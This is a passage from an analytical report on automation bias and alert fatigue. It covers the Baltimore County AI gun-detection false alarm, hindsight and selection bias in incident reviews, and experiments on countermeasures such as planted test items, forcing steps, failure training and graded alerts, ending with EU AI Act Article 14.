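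The principal may also have had doubts. *Canceled AI Gun Alert Still Brought Armed Police*, a Bureau of AI blog post on the investigation and the lawsuit, reports that her text described the object as "maybe not" a gun. The officers who arrived six minutes later were responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon. If the blog post is right, the message lost her uncertainty before it reached the officers, so they had less reason for caution than she did.

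#### How the threshold fits in

The system has sent thousands of alerts since the district bought it in 2023, and the inspector general found that fewer than 1% required a call to the police. The students count the rest as false positives in their complaint, according to WBAL's *Maryland high students filed lawsuit after chips bag triggered armed police response*. Some of those alerts may have been correct, such as ones about a police officer's gun, so the figure is probably close to the system's positive predictive value but not the same measure.

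Software doesn't have to be crude to produce such a low figure. Guns at schools are so rare that false alarms far outnumber real events even when each camera seldom raises one. The students' lawyer puts the number of false positives at 12 a day, and the inspector general counted about 9,500 cameras, so the average camera would raise a false alarm roughly once in two years.

According to International Business Times UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun, Sending Armed Police*, the complaint also alleges that the alert had a 90% confidence rating. Anyone who read the rating as a 90% chance of a gun would have been badly misled, unless alerts with high ratings were far more accurate than other alerts. The rating more likely describes how closely the image resembled a gun.

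Omnilert told WMAR-2 News that it builds the system to send on anything that could be a firearm, because missing a real gun is the worst possible outcome. The then superintendent argued similarly that the program "did what it was supposed to do", according to CBS News' *Baltimore County students sue over AI system*. This approach is sensible if a false alarm takes two minutes of a trained reviewer's time, but the threshold is only right if cancelling an alert reliably stops the response. A false alarm that can put teenagers on their knees at gunpoint does far more harm, so either the threshold or the process after it needs to change.

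Sending an alert to more people makes it less likely that everyone overlooks a real gun, but more likely that someone acts on a false alarm. If each of 15 recipients independently had a 1% chance of missing a cancellation and calling for help, the chance that at least one would do so is about 14%. The inspector general recommended that the district reconsider how many people receive alerts, have staff view them in Omnilert's app instead of text messages, and hold training twice a year. According to WMAR-2 News' *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color*, the investigators also warned that the district loses control over an alert once the police are involved.

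The inspector general found no evidence of racial bias in the software, which the investigators said responds to objects, not race. The student's grandfather disputes this. He also asked whether the principal would have called the police about white students. Examining the software can't answer that question, because it concerns the principal's decision.

### Hindsight and selection

All of these accounts come from people who already knew the outcome. Fischhoff (1975), in *Hindsight ≠ Foresight*, had people read about obscure historical events, such as a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and judge how likely each possible outcome had been. Those who knew the real outcome rated it more likely than those who didn't, even when he asked them to answer as if they didn't know. This tendency is called *hindsight bias*.

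Erlanger's auditors had this kind of advantage. They examined four months of records from one nurse, whom they had good reason to suspect, while Sentri7 had to search the records of everyone who handled drugs. A mismatch that stands out in a known thief's records might look like sloppy record-keeping in anyone else's. The Target alerts also stand out more now, because they appear in a timeline with almost nothing else in it, while the analysts in Minneapolis saw them among whatever else arrived that day.

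Hindsight can also distort how people judge a false alarm. The principal's call can easily seem reckless to someone who knows that the student had a bag of chips. If he had been carrying a gun and the three officials had cancelled the alert by mistake, people would now praise her for checking the picture herself.

Investigations also suffer from selection bias, because they usually begin only after something has gone badly wrong. Suppose analysts dismiss 10,000 alerts in a year, ten of which were for real attacks. Investigators who study those ten will find that someone dismissed a correct alert every time, even though the analysts were right about 99.9% of the alerts they dismissed. Investigating more cases chosen this way would not reveal that rate or show whether a different policy would have done better.

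The Kenwood case reached the public because the police drew their guns. Reviewers must have cancelled alerts on many other evenings without anyone making a call, and those evenings would show how reliable the arrangement usually is. In the Erlanger case, colleagues discovered the theft because the nurse could barely stand. Someone who stole fentanyl to sell, and came to work sober, might have gone on stealing for years. The $670 million in the TD Bank case likewise covers only the three networks that prosecutors described, so it gives little indication of how much money was laundered through the unmonitored payments.

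Events are also more likely to be investigated if the system flagged them. An alert leaves a timestamped record, usually with the name of someone who could have acted, which gives investigators and lawyers a place to start. An event that the filter never scored leaves no such record. Collections of well-known incidents will therefore tend to contain too many dismissed alerts and too few gaps in coverage, and analysts will tend to be blamed in them more often than the people who chose the thresholds or decided which data to collect.

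A single case can still disprove a claim that something never happens. The Kenwood case of October 2025 showed that a false alarm can do harm even when trained staff cancel it promptly. A case can also show where the failure occurred, which is often enough to rule out a remedy. More attentive analysts could not have caught the payments that TD Bank never screened, and a more sensitive filter would not have changed what OpenAI did about an account it had already found.

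Showing over-reliance also requires comparing what people did with and without the software. At Erlanger, records of how often staff audited drug use before and after the hospital bought Sentri7 would be directly relevant. In Nashville, the evidence would need to show whether the district dropped other precautions because it had the cameras.

To reduce the effect of hindsight, investigators could mix the dismissed alert with a few hundred others from the same weeks and ask experienced analysts who don't know about the incident which ones they would pursue. If most of them picked out the alert, the original team probably made an avoidable mistake. If most passed over it, the alert looked too much like the harmless ones, and replacing the team would not have helped.

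## Tests of measures meant to reduce missed events

After the Kenwood false alarm, the inspector general recommended measures such as regular training. The recommendations are sensible, but one evening's events can't show whether they would work. Researchers have run controlled tests of several similar measures, mostly on students and paid volunteers. Some of these measures are meant to keep people examining data that the software has not flagged, and others to keep them responding to flags.

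### Planted test items

At many airports, software projects a recorded X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb onto the image of a passenger's bag. The screener presses a button if she sees a threat, and a message then shows whether it was artificial. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger explain in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022) that the projected images counter the low-prevalence effect by making threats more common, and give screeners feedback that real bags almost never provide.

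Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested the principle on students searching for a letter among similar ones. In the first experiment, one display in ten contained the target. Adding 50 planted targets with feedback to 250 ordinary displays improved detection of the ordinary targets, with no increase in false alarms. In a later experiment, 32 students found 75.6% of the ordinary targets with planted ones mixed in and 68.0% without them, so misses fell by about a quarter. Eye tracking showed that the students looked sooner at letters that resembled the targets they had seen most often, but didn't look at more letters before giving up.

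Planting targets has a serious limit. When students searched for two different letters and the researchers planted only one of them, the students got no better at detecting the other. A bank that planted familiar money-mule transfers might therefore make its analysts better at finding those transfers but not at finding a new scheme, which is the kind of event its filter is most likely to miss.

The first experiment also planted many targets, raising the share of displays with a target from 10% to 25%. To reach 25% among its unflagged transfers, the invented bank would have to plant one stolen transfer for every three real transfers that analysts read. Planting fewer may still help, since a letter that made up only a fifth of the planted targets showed a small benefit.

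Planted items take up time that reviewers could spend on other work, such as double reading, in which two people read each image. Chen and Howe (2016) compared the two approaches in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*. They had one volunteer read each image instead of two, and used the time saved to show volunteers extra images that always contained a target. In the version with simulated tumours, volunteers found more of the real targets but also raised more false alarms, with no convincing evidence that they had become better at distinguishing images with targets from those without. Chen and Howe concluded that they couldn't recommend a clinical trial. Their volunteers were few and untrained, so radiologists might do better.

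*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that one team tried seven measures against the low-prevalence effect, and only bursts of frequent targets with feedback improved detection of rare ones. The bursts also increased false alarms, so they involve the same tradeoff as lowering the threshold.

Hopkin reports in *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* that professional airport screeners found more threats during a burst of frequent ones and continued to perform better when threats became rare again. But Chen and Howe cite research in which the effect of a burst wore off over a few dozen images, so an airport would have to repeat the bursts throughout a shift.

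The largest data set comes from four years of cabin-baggage screening at a European airport. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (2025), analysed 1.2 million planted images shown to 728 screeners. They compared the screeners' scores on these images with their results in covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. Screeners who scored one standard deviation higher on the planted images had nearly 50% higher odds of finding the hidden item in a covert test.

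Planted images are therefore a reasonable way to compare screeners. The study doesn't show that planting them improves detection, because the airport had no comparison group working without them. Screeners also found a smaller share of the items in covert tests (79%) than of the planted images, so the planted-image scores overstate their performance.

One reason may be that some planted images are easy to recognise as artificial. Riz à Porta and colleagues had 51 screeners rate 600 planted images, and 34% of the images looked wrong or showed an implausible scene, such as a gun on top of a small purse. A screener who learns to spot these images can score well without getting better at finding weapons. Buser and colleagues also warn that a screener may think a bag is safe when a message tells her that no threat was planted. The message means only that whatever she noticed wasn't artificial,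 which should make her more worried.

### Deciding before seeing the advice

A *cognitive forcing function* is a step that makes people think before they accept an answer. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation, where examples include checklists and a pause before a diagnosis.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested ways to reduce over-reliance on AI advice with 199 people recruited online. Participants looked at photos of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI offered advice that was right on three-quarters of the questions. Some participants saw the advice and an explanation immediately. Others had to make their own choice first, wait for the advice, or ask for it.

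| | No AI | Advice shown at once | Advice with a forcing step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's wrong choice | – | 64% | 48% |

The forcing step reduced over-reliance, but participants who had it still did much worse on the misleading questions than people with no AI. Their overall score was only one point higher than that of people who saw the advice immediately. Their 19-point gain on the misleading questions, which made up a quarter of the test, should have raised the overall score by almost five points. They must therefore have lost about five points on the questions where the advice was right, presumably because they rejected some good advice.

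That estimate is rough because it comes from rounded averages. If it is about right, a forcing step would lead to fewer correct choices when the software is wrong less than about one time in five. The step could still be worth having if following bad advice does much more harm than rejecting good advice.

The three kinds of forcing step didn't differ significantly, so this isn't evidence that deciding first works better than the other two. Participants rated the system as more complex when it had such a step. Those who trusted the AI more and liked the system better tended to do worse when the advice was wrong, so user satisfaction is a poor way to choose between designs.

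The AI in this experiment always made a suggestion, so the experiment tested commission errors. Using the same method against omission errors would require a reviewer to judge every item before learning whether the filter had flagged it. A radiologist who already reads every mammogram can do that, but bank analysts can't do it for 90,000 transfers a month, because the filter exists to spare them that work.

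### Letting people see the software fail

Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), trained engineering students to run a simulated spacecraft's life-support system with software that announced and diagnosed faults. The researchers warned all the students that the software could fail and told them to cross-check it. During training, half the students saw the software miss two of ten faults, while it worked perfectly for the rest.

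In the test that followed, the software reported nine faults correctly and then missed the tenth. Eight of the ten students who had only heard the warning (80%) missed that fault too, compared with two of the eleven who had seen the software fail (18%). The students who had seen failures had also checked the system's readings about a third more often while the software was reporting no faults.

The difference disappeared at the next unannounced fault, which about a fifth of each group missed. The first group had apparently learned from one real miss what the second had learned in training, so the training protected students mainly against the first miss. That protection might last longer at a bank, where analysts seldom find out what the filter missed and so may never learn this on the job.

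Seeing missed faults did not make students more careful about wrong diagnoses. When the software misdiagnosed a fault at the end of the test, 74% of students followed its advice, with almost no difference between the groups. Experience of wrong diagnoses does seem to help. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, in *Misuse of automation* (2010), ran a similar simulation with 88 students, all instructed to cross-check. Two of the 44 who had already met one wrong diagnosis in the session followed the next one, compared with nine of the 44 who had not met one before. Training probably has to include every kind of failure that people will face, since experience of one kind may not carry over to another.

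Of the 11 students who followed the wrong diagnosis, five had opened every reading that could have exposed it, so telling those five to check more would not have helped. Four of them seem not to have taken in what they saw, which supports Parasuraman and Manzey's suggestion that people can look at information without processing it.

The same two researchers concluded in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. They are right that training cannot eliminate it, but the experiments above suggest that the right training can reduce it. How long the benefit lasts is unknown. Bahner and colleagues tested students in groups of about a dozen, on the same day they trained them, and the software missed a fifth of the faults during training. A nurse who works for a year with software that rarely fails may forget what the training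 taught.

### Holding people accountable

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000), in *Accountability and Automation Bias*, found that people made fewer automation-bias errors when they had to answer for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. Accountability is inexpensive to introduce, but its effect probably depends on what people answer for. An analyst whose manager counts closed alerts has a reason to close them quickly. Fear of blame can also produce more false alarms, as with the outsourced security analysts who forwarded doubtful alerts to avoid fines.

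Managers can't hold screeners accountable for misses that nobody discovers. Planted items reveal misses, and some airports reward or penalise screeners according to their scores on them. Scoring individuals fairly requires many planted items, however. Buser and colleagues calculated that an average of 214 planted images per screener was needed to reach the minimum reliability they recommend for decisions with consequences for individuals. The average screener saw 345 in half a year, but many saw fewer. A bank that planted two test cases a month could learn something about its analysts as a group, but almost nothing about any individual analyst.

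### Fewer alerts and graded alerts

The obvious way to reduce alert fatigue is to issue fewer alerts. A trial of this measure has to count missed events as well as alerts, because switching off the filter would also reduce the number of alerts.

Two studies described earlier found that reducing alerts can also cause real events to be missed. In the GEMINI study of breast screening, a stricter threshold would have missed one cancer, and in Canale's simulated company, the language models that closed false alarms also missed attacks. Neither study measured whether people responded better to the remaining alerts, which is the intended benefit. In GEMINI, the loss would have been offset if a shorter queue had helped reviewers catch one cancer they would otherwise have dismissed.

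Grouping repeated alerts looks safer, because a second alert about the same problem adds little, but it is safe only if it doesn't hide new events. Nobody needed to hear each of the 211 alarms an hour from the intensive-care patient's monitor, for example. U.S. Bank's rule against new alerts on recently flagged accounts also limited repeats, but it hid productive alerts. One way to avoid this is to merge alerts only when they concern the same transactions.

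A graded alert shows how likely the event is, for example amber for "possible" and red for "probable". This could preserve trust in the most reliable alerts. In the experiment by Wiczorek and colleagues, students ignored accurate green cues when a quarter of the red cues were wrong. Moving the doubtful red cues into an amber category would have made the remaining red cues more accurate. Students might then have trusted both red and green, but the experiment did not test this because it used only two colours.

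Grading alerts carries its own risk, as the severity labels in security centres show. Once staff learn that amber alerts are usually false, they may stop opening them and miss the real events among them. Suppose that, of 100 real events, 60 trigger red alerts and another 30 trigger amber alerts. If staff missed 40% of all flagged events before grading, they missed 36. If they now catch every red event but ignore all amber alerts, they miss 30, a small improvement. If they ignore amber alerts and still miss 15% of the red events, they miss 39, so grading has made things worse even though the response to red alerts improved greatly. Both outcomes would look like successes in a trial that reported only the response to red alerts.

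In *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability*, Conklin, Gao and North (2026) propose varying the number of alerts with the reviewer's workload. Their example is a submarine crew member who watches for cyberattacks while helping to run the combat system. The software would estimate how busy the crew was from the boat's depth, nearby vessels and recent manoeuvres. When the crew was busy, the software would handle more low-value alerts itself. It would also record everything it had hidden and periodically force someone to review a sample.

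Conklin and colleagues present this design without results and call its central claim a hypothesis. They expect forced reviews to keep people alert by making the automation's reliability seem to vary, as it actually did for the more watchful group in Parasuraman and colleagues' flight simulation. But reviewing a random sample doesn't change how often software fails, and a crew that kept finding no misses in the samples might come to trust the software more. Bahner and colleagues' results suggest adding some known misses to each sample, so that reviewers regularly see what a failure looks like.

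### Do explanations cure over-reliance?

Evidence is mixed on whether showing reviewers the reasons for the software's answer reduces over-reliance. In theory, it should help them recognise a bad reason. *Trusting the Tool* cites research on people in which explanations increased over-reliance, and other research in which they reduced it. Explanations helped when checking the software's answer was easy compared with doing the whole task unaided.

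If an alert on a transfer comes with the explanation that the account is six days old, an analyst can check that in seconds. If the explanation is that the customer's spending differs from that of similar customers, she would have to repeat much of the software's work to check it. She may accept it because it sounds reasonable, and feel more confident than she would with no explanation.

In Buçinca and colleagues' experiment, the explanations did little to help participants catch the AI's mistakes. They compared the flavour and carbohydrate content of possible replacements for the ingredient the AI had chosen. When the AI overlooked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, the explanation therefore compared replacements for the wrong food. When this advice appeared immediately, participants chose the right ingredient only 8% of the time. The experiment can't show that the explanations themselves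 did harm, because nobody received the AI's advice without an explanation.

*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. All four tested experts on tasks that matched their work. Many of the nine tested online workers with no stake in the result, on tasks such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. The survey suggests that much of the reported bias arose because participants had no incentive to check.

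That may be part of the answer, but the numbers are small, and the survey's breakdown of the nine studies adds up to ten. Experts also know more than online workers, so motivation may not explain the difference. Expertise does not fully protect against wrong advice, which misled clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' survey and radiologists in Dratsch and colleagues' experiment, even though both groups were doing familiar tasks.

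Explanations are also less useful for catching missed events if a filter explains only its flags, because reviewers then have no explanation to check when it wrongly leaves an item unflagged.

### Article 14 and the value of awareness

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that people overseeing high-risk AI systems be able to remain aware of the possible tendency of "automatically relying or over-relying" on a system's output, as quoted in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026). This applies especially to systems that give people information or recommendations for their decisions. A 2026 amendment moved the duties for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027 for some and August 2, 2028 for others, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

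The wording leaves open how much a provider has to do, and a warning in the manual might satisfy a narrow reading. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* argues for a broader reading, under which providers would have to take measures that actually make automation bias less likely. The recruitment paper turns the article into questions for anyone assessing hiring software, such as whether the interface offers several possible outputs instead of one, or reveals its output in stages. These are the researchers' suggestions, not requirements in the Act.

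Experiments give little reason to think that knowing an automated system can fail is enough to prevent missed events. In Bahner and colleagues' experiment, most students who received only a warning still missed the first unannounced fault. In Skitka and colleagues' flight experiment, students missed many events even though they knew the monitor could fail.

Neither experiment measured the effect of the warning, because everyone who used the software received one. People without a warning might have done even worse. To test this, researchers would need one group with no warning, one with a warning, and one with a warning that had also seen the software fail. They would also need to retest people months later, since a warning that works on the first day may not work after a year of accurate results.

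A warning can also make people too sceptical. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* says that measures against over-reliance may lead overseers to discount correct output, and that the Act could encourage providers to err in that direction. The paper suggests that lawmakers may have been willing to accept some human error to keep people making the decisions. In screening, an overseer who dismisses a correct flag misses a real event, and with a sensitive filter those misses can easily outnumber the extra events she finds among unflagged items. A provider testing a warning therefore needs to count both the events missed this way and the extra events found.
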